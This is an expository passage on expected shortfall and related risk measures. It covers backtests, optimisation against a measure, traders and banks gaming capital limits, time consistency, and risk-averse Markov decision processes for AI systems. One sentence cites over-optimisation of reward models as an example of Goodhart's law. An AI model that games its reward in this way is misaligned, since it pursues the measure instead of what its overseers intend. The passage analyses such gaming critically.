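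The rank test uses the position of each day's loss in the distribution the bank forecast for that day, so the bank must store those distributions. The combined test needs only two numbers a day, because its threshold is almost the same for most tail shapes.

Acerbi and Szekely simulated how often the tests catch a bad model in 250 days, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. In the table, losses are nearly normal under the model.

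| Error in the model | Combined test | Rank test | VaR exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses are 14% larger than forecast | 47% | 39% | 39% |
| All losses are 34% larger than forecast | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Variance is right, but the tail is much heavier | 12% | 49% | 12% |

In the last row, the true ES is 23% above the forecast. Errors like this were supposed to justify replacing VaR, but the combined test is no better at detecting this one than counting VaR exceptions. The severity test does better if the VaR forecast is correct. In a similar simulation with a correct 97.5% VaR, it detected the heavy tail 70% of the time, compared with about 20% each for the combined test and the exception count.

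Researchers still use these methods. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025), for example, tests ordinary and stressed ES forecasts with them.

The combined test is also very sensitive to the VaR forecast. If losses are normal and the bank reports the correct ES but a VaR that is 10% too low, the average that the test compares with ES is 44% too high. If the VaR is 10% too high, that average is 33% too low, which can hide an understated ES. In a later paper, Acerbi and Szekely propose a test that is much less sensitive to VaR. The reserve formula shows how this is possible. Its average cost is flat near the minimum, so a VaR that is 10% too high or too low raises the measured ES by only about 2%. Because any error in VaR pushes the measured ES up, it can make the bank's reported ES look too low but cannot hide an understatement.

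### Betting against the forecast

Supervisors want to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but many tests are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) lists this among the faults of earlier expected shortfall (ES) backtests, along with restrictive assumptions and error rates that are correct only in very large samples. It analyses a method by Wang, Wang and Ziegel that avoids all three.

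The method works like a series of bets. A supervisor starts with 1 unit of play money and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it each day against the bank's forecasts. If the bank reports a VaR of $z$ and an ES of $r$, each unit staked pays back

$$e = \frac{\max(L - z,\, 0)}{\alpha\,(r - z)}$$

If both forecasts are correct, the average of $e$ is 1 and the bet is fair. If the VaR is correct and the reported ES is too high, the supervisor loses money on average. A person who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 10% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 10. The supervisor can therefore check the total every day and reject the model as soon as the total reaches 10, with at most a 10% chance of rejecting a correct model.

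Suppose the bank reports a 97.5% VaR of 5 and an ES of 8, and the supervisor stakes 1% of its money each day. A day without an exception costs the supervisor that 1%. If the bank loses 8, the supervisor's money is multiplied by 1.39, and if the bank loses 20, it almost triples.

Even with this method, small errors take a long time to detect. Suppose the VaR of 5 is correct, the true ES is 9.5, and the excess over VaR follows an exponential distribution. With the best constant stake, about 0.5%, the money grows by about 0.1% a day and takes about nine years to reach 10. If the true ES is 14, reaching 10 takes about 16 months.

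The method also needs a correct VaR. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows that with any incorrect VaR below the reported ES, the average of $e$ exceeds 1 even if the ES is correct. For normal losses, the average is 1.09 if the VaR is 10% too low and 1.22 if it is 10% too high, so the supervisor would eventually reject a correct ES.

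Wang and Yu do without a VaR forecast by following a separate series of bets for each plausible VaR and rejecting the model only when even the least successful series has reached the threshold. Deciding which VaRs are plausible requires an assumption about the losses. For market data, they assume that the level and volatility of losses depend on recent losses in a standard way. Some such assumption is unavoidable. They cite a proof that no bet on a single loss, using only that loss and the ES forecast, can be both safe for every distribution with a finite mean and profitable against every ES forecast that is too low.

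*Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (Du, Escanciano and Pei, 2026) addresses a different problem, which arises when forecasts use many predictors. Statisticians usually fit such models by shrinking the coefficients towards zero, which biases the estimates. In simulations, this bias made conventional backtests reject the best possible ES specification far too often. Testing on fresh data does not by itself solve the problem. The paper's correction removes from the test whatever a small change in the fitted ES model could explain.

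The corrected backtest was applied to the risk of very weak economic growth in the G7 countries, with 64 predictors. For the United States, a method that selects predictors for forecasting added no financial variables to a model based on past growth alone. The corrected backtest still rejected the growth-only model, because some financial variables contained information about the tail. In the Canadian data, the correction changed some rejections to passes and vice versa.

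### Is ES still the better choice?

Yamai and Yoshiba judged ES better than VaR on tail risk, subadditivity and consistency with expected utility, but worse on the stability of its estimates. Danielsson and Zhou give more weight to stability, and argue that the theoretical advantages of ES do not carry over to its statistical performance.

Ruodu Wang and Ričardas Zitikis made an axiomatic case for ES in 2021. Their main axiom is that a measure should not reward concentration. If two positions suffer their worst losses in the same event, holding both should need as much capital as holding them separately. Expectiles fail this, as the share and the call option show. Wang and Zitikis prove that, up to scale, only ES satisfies this axiom together with monotonicity, law invariance and a continuity condition that stops approximations from understating risk. This is a strong argument if the loss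 distribution is known, but it doesn't make the distribution easier to estimate.

The backtesting objection to ES is weaker than it seemed in 2013, because supervisors now have several usable tests. They could add the severity test to the existing VaR backtest with little extra work. However, the ES that determines a bank's capital under the new rules is based on the worst twelve months since 2007. Losses in an ordinary year should be well below that figure, so passing a backtest in such a year is very weak evidence that the bank's capital would be enough in a crisis.

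## What happens when someone optimises against the measure?

A backtest treats the bank's positions as fixed, but the bank chooses its positions, and often its model, with the capital requirement in mind. A measure that was accurate for the old portfolio may be badly wrong for a new one that the bank picked because its measured risk was low. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once a government uses them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law, and the over-optimisation of reward models is another example of it.

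### A bet on noise

Suppose two shares have independent returns with the same distribution. An investor who doesn't know this has five observations of each, and wants the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk. The right answer is to put half the money in each share. But there is a 1/16 chance that one share beats the other all five times (1/32 for each share).

Suppose the first share beat the second by at least 0.5 in every observation. The investor can buy an extra $a$ units of the first share and short (borrow and sell) $a$ units of the second. In the data, this bet always gains at least $0.5a$, so its estimated risk is at most $-0.5a$ under any coherent measure. By subadditivity, adding the bet to a portfolio lowers the estimated risk by at least $0.5a$. A larger bet lowers it further, so no portfolio has the lowest estimated risk. If the returns are normal with a standard deviation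 of 1, the true 97.5% ES of the bet is about $3.3a$.

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that if short selling is unlimited and one portfolio beats another throughout the sample, an optimiser can lower the estimated risk without limit under every coherent measure. They first found the problem in expected shortfall (ES). Variance is less vulnerable because it can't fall below zero.

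For the most cautious version of ES, which counts only the single worst loss, they give the exact probability that a lowest-risk portfolio exists. With $N$ assets and $T \ge N$ observations, it is

$$\frac{1}{2^{T-1}}\sum_{k=N-1}^{T-1}\binom{T-1}{k}$$

if returns follow a normal distribution or another from the same "elliptical" family. Two assets and five observations give 15/16, as above. With 100 assets, the optimisation fails about once in 2,000 samples if there are 250 observations, but 44% of the time with 200 observations and 91% of the time with 180.

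In very large problems the change is abrupt. For the worst loss, it happens at a critical ratio of one asset to two observations, or 0.5. Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard, in *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, put the critical ratio for 80% ES at 0.4945, and it is even closer to 0.5 at the levels banks use. For variance, the critical ratio is 1.

Below the critical ratio, a solution exists but may be poor. *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015) compares the true ES of the portfolio an investor would choose using limited data with that of the best portfolio. The figures below are for 100 assets with independent, normally distributed returns and 97.5% ES.

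| Excess of true ES over the best possible | Observations needed | Years of daily data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 |
| 25% | 1,200 | 5 |
| 10% | 3,500 | 14 |
| 5% | 7,200 | 29 |

Heavier tails would require even more data. An investor who fits a normal distribution, the approach that *The instability of downside risk measures* (2008) examines, needs fewer observations, about 680 for an excess of 10%, but only because the returns in this test are normal. As the number of observations falls towards the critical ratio, the estimated ES of the chosen portfolio shrinks to zero while its true ES grows without limit.

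One remedy is to ban short selling. In the example with two shares, the investor then puts everything into whichever share did better in the sample. The true ES of that portfolio is 41% higher than that of an even split, and the other share may do better in the next sample.

Regularisation is a gentler approach that adds a penalty to the estimated risk, such as $\eta \sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the amount held in asset $i$ and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the estimated risk falls by 0.5 for each unit moved from the second share to the first. The penalised optimum is then $1/(8\eta)$ units away from an even split. With $\eta = 0.25$ everything goes into the first share, and with $\eta = 1$ the split is 62.5% to 37.5%. The penalty can also represent the cost of selling a large position, which is the same liquidity argument that motivated convex risk measures.

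Papp, Caccioli and Kondor (2016), in *Bias-variance trade-off in portfolio optimization under Expected Shortfall with $\ell_2$ regularization*, found that even a weak penalty of this kind removes the breakdown. A strong enough penalty cuts the data needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about four. That would reduce 7,200 observations to 1,800, which is still seven years of daily data. With much less data than that, the penalty largely determines the portfolio. The test also favoured the penalty, because all the assets were identical and so the correct answer was equal holdings, which is where the penalty pulls the portfolio anyway.

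### Selling insurance against a disaster

More data would not help if the person choosing the positions wants to take risks that the measure misses. VaR makes this easy, because a bank can use options to move its losses beyond the quantile. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) warned regulators about this loophole. ES should be harder to evade, but a trader can get around it too.

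Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in 10,000, and the market pays 0.005 for each unit of insurance against it, which is fifty times the expected payout. A trader sells insurance and keeps the premium in cash. The disaster makes up 0.4% of the worst 2.5% of cases, so the average payout in those cases is 0.004 per unit, less than the premium. The 97.5% ES is therefore negative, and it falls as the trader sells more.

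| Insurance sold | Premium | Loss in the disaster | 97.5% ES | Entropic risk, $\theta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 99.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 497.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 995 | −1 | 111 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 9,950 | −10 | 9,029 |

A trader who earns a tenth of the profits gets a bonus of 5 for selling 10,000 units, and loses only their job if the disaster happens. A bank's shareholders also have this limited liability, since they can't lose more than their shares are worth.

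Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, studied traders who care little about how large an extreme loss is. In many standard market models, a limit on ES does not lower the highest expected utility such a trader can reach. The trader gets there with positions like the one above, which almost always make a modest gain but very rarely make an enormous loss. The result requires a "complete" market, where anyone can trade any payoff, and a ratio of price to probability that has no upper bound.

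The Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, meets both conditions, but only for extremely rare events. Suppose shares are expected to earn 0.4 standard deviations a year more than cash. The price of one-year insurance then reaches forty times the probability of a payout, the ratio needed to defeat 97.5% ES, only if the insurance is limited to falls of more than nine standard deviations. A normal distribution gives such a fall a probability of about one in $10^{20}$, so a bank would struggle to find anyone to buy the insurance.

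Armstrong and Brigo's (2019) follow-up paper, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, doesn't assume a complete market. It defines a $\rho$-arbitrage as a position that costs nothing, has no measured risk and might make money. If anyone can buy any quantity at the going price, a limit on a coherent measure fails to restrain a risk-neutral trader with limited liability exactly when such a position exists. By the same algebra as for the two shares, subadditivity and positive homogeneity let the trader add any multiple of the position without raising the measured risk.

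They looked for such positions among S&P 500 index options, using the buying and selling prices quoted on five days in February 2014. They fitted a standard model of changing volatility to past returns and found $\rho$-arbitrage on all five days, even for ES over the worst 0.4% of cases. A position that passes that test also passes at 2.5%, the level in the Basel rules. Some of these positions may exploit errors in the fitted model rather than real bargains, but a limit calculated from the same model would still allow them. ES works much better if the only assets have normally distributed returns. A $\rho$-arbitrage at the 1% level would then need an expected return above cash of more than 2.665 standard deviations, which is unrealistic over a year or less.

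The problem can also arise without bad incentives. In *Mean-$\rho$ portfolio selection and $\rho$-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, Herdegen and Khan (2020) consider an ordinary investor who wants a high expected return for a given level of risk. They show that there may be no best portfolio, because a larger one can always be better. They also show that only a coherent measure as conservative as the worst-case measure rules this out in every market.

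For ES, they show that the market is safe if and only if some model consistent with market prices assigns positive probability to the same events as the reference model and keeps every state's probability below $1/\alpha$ times its reference value, by some margin. Scenario sets help explain why. Under a model that matches market prices, a position that costs nothing has an expected loss of zero, so if that model is in the scenario set, the worst expected loss can't be negative. The insurance example fails the condition because the market price implies a disaster probability of 0.5%, but the scenario set of 97.5% ES allows at most 0.4%.

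Armstrong and Brigo recommend a limit on expected utility, with a utility function that penalises large losses more than proportionally. They prove that such a limit works in any market with finitely many assets and no true arbitrage, meaning no free position that can gain but never lose. Limiting the entropic measure is one way to do this, because it caps the average of $e^{\theta L}$. In the last column of the table, the trader can sell about 565 units before needing any capital, and the requirement then rises steeply. But the evidence for this remedy is a theorem that assumes the bank knows the probability of the disaster.

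A scenario limit doesn't require that probability. The bank can forbid any position that would lose more than 500 in the disaster, which stops the trader at about 500 units. But the trader can then sell insurance against a disaster that isn't on the list.

Another possibility is to check the limit more often. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) points out that Armstrong and Brigo apply the limit only once, and argues that applying it throughout trading makes a big difference. That seems right for a trader who builds up risk gradually. Frequent checks would do less about the insurance in the table, because its measured risk is negative from the start.

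Armstrong and Brigo cite earlier work by Basak and Shapiro in which even a risk-averse investor meets a VaR limit by reducing losses in some states and accepting larger losses in the worst ones.

### Choosing the model

A trading desk can also change its risk model while keeping the same positions. In early 2012, a trader in JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office held such a large position in credit derivatives that the market nicknamed him the "London Whale". The bank eventually lost more than $6 billion on the position.

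The office had recently switched to a new VaR model, which halved the office's calculated risk overnight. US Senate investigators described the model in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. Its developer had built it at the portfolio manager's request and also ran it. Parts of it were untested, and staff had to upload trading data by hand every day. According to Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013), the bank's own report found a spreadsheet formula error that had lowered the VaR.

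If a desk has a fixed VaR limit, a new model that halves the VaR of each position has the same effect as doubling the limit. A request to double the limit would probably prompt questions about the position, whereas the new model can pass for a technical improvement.

A bank can lower its reported risk without a faulty spreadsheet by switching methods. Danielsson, James and colleagues compared six industry methods, and switching from the one with the highest VaR to the one with the lowest would typically cut reported risk by about 43%. A supervisor might reasonably approve either method.

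The usual remedy is independent validation, in which people who don't answer to the traders test a model before anyone uses it. JPMorgan had an approval process, and the model passed it. According to the magazine CFO's summary of the bank's task force findings, a risk committee had approved the model, and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the Chief Investment Office. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the position. The *CIO Task Force Update* (JPMorgan Chase, July 2012) had already described the office's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter as poor.

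In February 2012, another of the bank's risk gauges projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, and a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*. The close match with the final loss may be partly luck, but the bank had a warning and nobody with enough authority acted on it. The case is good evidence that weak validation is dangerous, but it doesn't show how many losses strong validation prevents.

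Backtesting is a slow substitute. If a model reports half the true 99% VaR and losses are normally distributed, losses exceed the reported figure on about 12% of days. A desk would break the 2019 standard's limit of 12 exceptions after about five months, by which time it could have built a much larger position. A simpler safeguard would be to run the old and new models side by side for a while and apply the limit to whichever figure is higher, so that the switch couldn't allow the desk a larger position than the old model did.

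### When every bank follows the same rule

A rule can cause trouble even when no bank or trader exploits it and every bank follows it honestly. The 2001 response to Basel II, by Goodhart, Hyun Song Shin and others, makes this its first objection. Banks forecast risk much as meteorologists forecast the weather, as if their own actions had no effect on it. But market prices move because people trade, so risk is partly "endogenous", meaning that market participants create it themselves.

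Suppose ten banks each hold 100 of the same security and have capital of 10, and the rule requires capital at least equal to VaR. At first VaR is 10% of the holding, so every bank exactly meets the requirement. Then markets become more volatile and VaR rises to 12.5%, so each bank can hold only 80. If one bank sells 20, the price might fall by 0.4%. If all ten sell, it might fall by 4%, which reduces their capital and raises measured volatility, so they have to sell again. If every 1% fall forces sales that lower the price by another 0.5%, the total fall is twice the original one. If those sales lower it by another 1% or more, the selling continues until someone not bound by the rule buys.

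Daníelsson and colleagues add that the rule also restrains potential buyers. Without it, banks more willing to take risks could buy from more cautious ones when prices fall. In simulations by two of them and the economist Jean-Pierre Zigrand, VaR rules lowered prices and liquidity, made shocks larger and longer, and could collapse a market that would otherwise have survived. These results come from a simple economic model, and Daníelsson and colleagues stress that they are not an argument against regulation in general. Danielsson (2003) argued that Basel II might increase risk for individual banks as well as for the system.

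The response also gives two historical examples. In 1987, many institutions used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling futures as prices fell, and the futures market stopped working properly when they all tried to sell at once. In October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, after banks and hedge funds that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to close their positions. Both cases show the danger of many traders following the same strategy, but they are weaker evidence about capital rules, because in neither case did a VaR requirement cause the traders to act alike.

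Replacing VaR with a better measure doesn't solve this problem. The same authors wanted regulators to draw on the work on coherent measures, but in their example a rule that used ES would still force the banks to sell. Publishing more information may not help either. A regulator who knows the banks' combined positions can set better requirements, but banks that all see the same figures may act even more alike.

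The most common proposal is a countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and may use in bad ones. Suppose supervisors had required each of the ten banks to hold 12.5 of capital while VaR was 10. When VaR rises to 12.5, the supervisors drop the extra requirement and no bank has to sell. If VaR doubles to 20, each bank must still cut its holding to 62.5, compared with 50 without the buffer.

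In 2001, Daníelsson and colleagues had two doubts about adjusting capital to the business cycle: supervisors would need to predict the cycle, which is notoriously difficult, and they would take on part of monetary policy, which many countries had deliberately given to someone else. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, which Goodhart and Shin co-wrote after the crisis, devotes a chapter to countercyclical rules, and the Basel Committee later added a countercyclical buffer to its standards. The case for the buffer here rests on how the mechanism should work, and the arithmetic above does not measure what buffers do in a real crisis.

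The stress period in the new trading rules should have a similar effect. It keeps the requirement high in calm markets, so when volatility returns, the requirement jumps only if the new crisis is worse for the bank's positions than the old one. But it also gives every bank a reason to prefer assets that held up well in past crises. If many banks buy the same supposedly safe assets, they will all need to sell them in the next crisis.

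## Does a worst case stay consistent over many steps?

The calculations so far measure the risk of a position only once. But a bank measures its risk again every day, and an AI system that acts in steps has to reconsider as it learns more. A worst case computed today can conflict with those computed tomorrow, even if the model is correct and doesn't change.

Suppose a position has a 10% chance of losing 100 on each of two days, independently. It loses 200 in total with probability 1%, 100 with probability 18%, and nothing otherwise. The 90% ES of the total is

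$$\frac{0.01 \times 200 + 0.09 \times 100}{0.1} = 110$$

The bank could also work backwards, one day at a time. On the second morning, the 90% ES of that day's loss will be 100, whatever happened on the first day. The bank will therefore put the total at 200 if it lost money on the first day and at 100 if it didn't. The 200 figure has a 10% chance, so the 90% ES of the two figures is 200, the most the position can lose.

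### Reversed plans or piled-up caution

Suppose an insurer will offer, on the second morning, to cover that day's loss for a premium of 90. A bank that measures the total once plans to refuse, because with the cover it would lose 190 with probability 10% and 90 otherwise, which would raise its ES from 110 to 190. But on the second morning it compares a certain loss of 90 with an ES of 100, and buys the cover. It does this whether or not it lost money on the first day, so new information doesn't explain the change. The most it is willing to pay rises from 10, the expected payout, when it makes the plan to 100 on the second morning.

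Time consistency rules this out. If one position is certain to look at least as risky as another tomorrow, it must look at least as risky today:

$$\rho_1(L) \ge \rho_1(L') \text{ in every state} \;\Rightarrow\; \rho_0(L) \ge \rho_0(L')$$

where $\rho_0$ is today's measure and $\rho_1$ is tomorrow's. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, compare the two approaches. Practitioners mostly apply one measure to the total, because it is easy to specify and to interpret. Measures that satisfy time consistency have the day-by-day form $\rho_0(L) = \rho_0(\rho_1(L))$, a result that Iancu and colleagues credit to Frank Riedel and several others.

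The day-by-day bank would pay up to 100 for the cover, today or tomorrow, so it never reverses its plan. But its caution grows with the number of days. Over ten days the day-by-day figure is 1,000, which the bank would lose only if it lost on all ten days, a one in ten billion chance. By comparison, the 90% ES of the ten-day total is about 285. Managers told Iancu and colleagues that they feared "overly conservative" results of this kind.

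A less strict daily measure would help, but the level needed would depend on the horizon. To match the one-time figure for this position, the bank would need a daily ES of about 82% for two days and 65% for ten. The day-by-day figure also depends on when the bank learns its results. If it learned both days' results together on the second evening, there would be only one step, and the measure would drop from 200 to 110 even though the losses were the same.

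Measuring day by day isn't always more cautious, either. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, give an example of a contract that pays 10 with probability 98.25%, 2.5 with probability 1%, and nothing otherwise. Measured today, its average payoff in the worst 1% of cases is 0.625. Measured after the first period, that average will be 1 whatever happens in that period. Someone using this measure would therefore swap the contract for a guaranteed 0.9 today and be certain to regret it after the first period.

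The timing of news can matter even when two positions have the same distribution of final values. Artzner and colleagues describe two such positions, which therefore have the same ES today. At the next date, the average payoff in the tail will be 1 in either state for the first position, but −5 in one state and 13 in the other for the second. A supervisor who may demand more capital at that date has a good reason to treat the positions differently, but no measure that depends only on the final distribution can do so.

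### Which scenario sets are consistent?

The ES set for the two-day position contains every model that multiplies the probability of each two-day path by at most ten. One such model makes a loss certain on the first day and leaves the second day's chance at 10%. Another makes a loss certain on the second day. A combined model that uses the first model until the first evening and the second model after that makes both losses certain. This raises the probability of losing on both days from 1% to 100%, a factor of a hundred, so the combined model lies outside the set.

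Artzner and colleagues call this operation pasting. A set of models is stable under pasting if we can take the first steps from one model and the later steps from others, with a different choice for each possible piece of news, and always get a model in the set. They report that stability is equivalent to recursivity, where the worst case over the whole period equals the worst case computed backwards step by step. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider reached the same condition from preferences. They called it rectangularity because the possible models for each step don't depend on the choices made for the others, just as the range of heights in a rectangle is the same at every point along its width.

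A bank can make any set rectangular by adding all the pasted models. Iancu and colleagues prove that this gives the smallest coherent, time-consistent measure that never falls below the original. This measure can be very cautious. If the chance of a loss on the second day is only 5%, the ES of the total is 105 and the day-by-day ES is 150, but the rectangular version of the original set gives 200. It reaches 200 because the original set limits the probability of whole paths, so a model that makes the first day's outcome unlikely enough can assign any probability to what follows.

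Replacing some of the steps with ordinary expectations gives a lower bound. In the original example, using ES on the first day and an expectation on the second gives $100 + 10 = 110$, which happens to be exact.

The entropic measure is consistent without any such repair. Let $\rho_{\theta,1}(L)$ be its value on the first evening. By definition, $e^{\theta\rho_{\theta,1}(L)}$ is the expected value of $e^{\theta L}$ given the news so far. Averaging over the news gives

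$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log E_P\big[e^{\theta \rho_{\theta,1}(L)}\big] = \frac{1}{\theta}\log E_P\big[e^{\theta L}\big] = \rho_\theta(L)$$

With $\theta = 0.05$, each day of the example has a risk of about 55.1, and the two days together have a risk of 110.3, whichever way we calculate it.

Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved in 2009 that, under mild technical conditions, a time-consistent risk measure must be entropic if it is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution of the loss. The entropic family here includes its two limiting cases, the expected loss and the largest possible loss, which are its only coherent members. So changing the level of ES can't make it time-consistent, and a bank that wants a coherent measure between these two extremes has to give up either law invariance or time consistency.

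The penalty explains why the entropic measure works. The KL divergence of a two-day model is the divergence of its first day plus the expected divergence of its second:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_1 \,\|\, P_1) + E_Q\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_{2|1} \,\|\, P_{2|1})\big]$$

Pessimism on the first day therefore doesn't use up any allowance for the second.

Acciaio, Föllmer and Penner (2010), in *Risk assessment for uncertain cash flows*, study time consistency for convex measures in general, including measures that allow for doubt about the value of early and late payments. If a model is right, its expected discounted penalty should not grow as time passes. However, part of the penalty may fail to fade, which they call a "bubble". The bank then keeps giving that model too little weight, so its capital requirement can stay too low even in the long run.

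### Robust decisions in many steps

Most work on reinforcement learning describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). In each step the system is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and incurs a loss $c(s, a, s')$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. If the goal is the lowest expected total loss, the best achievable value from step $t$ onwards is

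$$V_t(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[c(s, a, s') + V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

Solving this backwards from the last step is called dynamic programming. It replaces a search over whole plans with one small problem per state and step.

In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, allowed for uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Their robust version takes the worst case over a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ in each step:

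$$V_t(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[c(s, a, s') + V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

This calculation is correct if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that choosing the worst probabilities in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another.

Rectangularity can also add models that nobody believes. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard in two stages. In each stage, one gust blows left with probability $q$ and right otherwise, and the developer knows only that $q$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. A leftward gust puts the robot in a ditch in the first stage, and a rightward gust does so in the second. Each fall adds a loss of 100. If $q$ is the same in both stages, the expected loss is $100q + 100(1-q) = 100$ for every possible $q$. The rectangular set lets $q$ be 0.7 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second, so the worst expected loss is 140. A robot trained to minimize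 that worst case would take a detour with a certain loss of 120. It also couldn't learn from the first gust, because the set for the second stage is the same whichever way the first gust blew.

Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, describe two ways to avoid this. One is the Bayesian approach of putting a prior on the unknown parameters and updating it as observations arrive. The other, taken by some researchers, is to drop rectangularity and look for the policy with the best worst case over a confidence region fitted to past data.

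Andrzej Ruszczyński replaced the expectation in each step of an MDP with a risk measure, so that the total is a nested expression such as $\rho_0(c_0 + \rho_1(c_1 + \rho_2(c_2)))$. If the one-step measures are coherent, this gives the robust equation with their scenario sets in place of $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. A developer who trains with ES in every step is therefore also training for the worst case when each step's transition probabilities can be up to $1/\alpha$ times their modeled values.

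Bäuerle and Glauner extend this connection to general state spaces and unbounded losses. They treat the robust problem as a game in which an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the probabilities after seeing the system's action. For certain choices of the scenario sets, the robust problem coincides with minimising a coherent risk measure of the total cost. Both players have optimal strategies that don't involve chance, since the system can't hide its move from nature by randomising. Bäuerle and Glauner also give a counterexample in which letting nature go first changes the answer. Their scenario sets contain only models that are absolutely continuous with respect to the reference model, so a robot that cannot fall in the reference model cannot fall in the worst case either.

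### A budget of errors

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues found a less cautious form of robustness. Suppose nature may multiply the transition probabilities at each step, but the product of the multipliers along any path can't exceed $1/\alpha$. The worst expected total is then the ES of the total. Godbout and Durand call $1/\alpha$ a "perturbation budget" in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025).

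In the two-day example, the budget is ten. If all of it is used to make the first loss certain, the chance of a loss on the second day stays at 10%, and the total expected loss is 110. The day-by-day measure resets the budget to ten each day, so both losses can be made certain and the total is 200.

The budget suits a simulator that is badly wrong in a few places and right elsewhere. It works much less well when an error affects every step. If the daily chance of losing 100 is really 20% instead of 10%, the expected loss over 100 days is 2,000, but the 90% ES under the original model is only about 1,550. A run with 20 losses, which is typical at the higher rate, is about 85 times as likely at that rate as at the lower one, far beyond the budget. The fixed cap on KL divergence had the same weakness when the bank pooled a thousand loans.

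Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for computing the best policy. It adds the remaining budget to the state as a current risk level. If nature uses the whole budget on the first loss, the level rises from 10% to 100%, so the system minimises its ordinary expected loss on the second day. The level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to divide into a grid. Many later papers adopted the method, and others applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

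The method doesn't always find the best policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a very small example. The example uses rewards, so ES is the average over the lowest outcomes, here the lowest half. The system starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 60% and −50 otherwise. In the second, it receives 10.

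With the safe choice, the lowest half of the outcomes are all 0, so ES is 0. With the gamble, the lowest half consists of a 20% chance of −50 and a 30% chance of 10, so ES is $(0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10)/0.5 = -14$. The best possible ES is 0, but the algorithm returns 4.

The error comes from the order of moves. Under ES, the system fixes its policy first, and nature then picks the worst weights for the two starting states. The algorithm lets the system choose its policy after seeing the weights. If nature puts all the weight on the first state, the system can gamble, for an average of 40. If nature puts little weight there, the system can play safe. Nature's best choice is a weight of 0.6 on the first state, which holds the system to $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$. But a real system never sees these weights, so it can't adapt to them, and using a finer grid doesn't fix the error.

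Hau and colleagues show that the decomposition gives the right ES for a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for eight years. A similar published decomposition for the measure with a cap on KL divergence gives wrong values even for such a policy. For VaR, a corrected decomposition works for evaluating policies and for finding the best one.

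An older approach avoids the problem by tracking the total loss so far. For any fixed reserve $t$, the reserve formula for ES depends only on the expected overshoot beyond $t$, so dynamic programming works, and we can then search for the best $t$. In the insurance example, the best reserve is 100. After a loss on the first day, the expected overshoot is 10 without the cover and 90 with it, so the bank refuses the cover, as it had planned. But the calculation is slower, because the running total has no natural limits.

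Godbout and Durand traced the failure to a mismatch in risk levels. When a policy depends on the risk level, the level needed to evaluate a path correctly may differ from the level at which the policy would take the actions on that path. The algorithm then overestimates the policy's ES of rewards and can select the policy because of that error.

They also showed that the method lacks a supposed advantage that had made it attractive, a single trained policy that works for every initial risk level. In another small problem from Hau and colleagues, the best action in one state depends on whether the initial level is 25%, 50% or 75%. The tracked level on reaching that state is 50% in all three cases, so a policy that sees only the state and the tracked level can't choose correctly for all of them. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

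The conflict over time remains even with a correct algorithm for the ES of the total. A system that follows a fixed policy will carry out the original plan, but one that recalculates ES at each step, counting only future losses, will buy the insurance for 90.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when the podcast AXRP interviewed her in 2021, developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel to address a problem with Bayesian learning. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require the learner's hypotheses to include the true environment, which is impossible if the environment is more complicated than the learner, for example because it contains other agents of the same kind.

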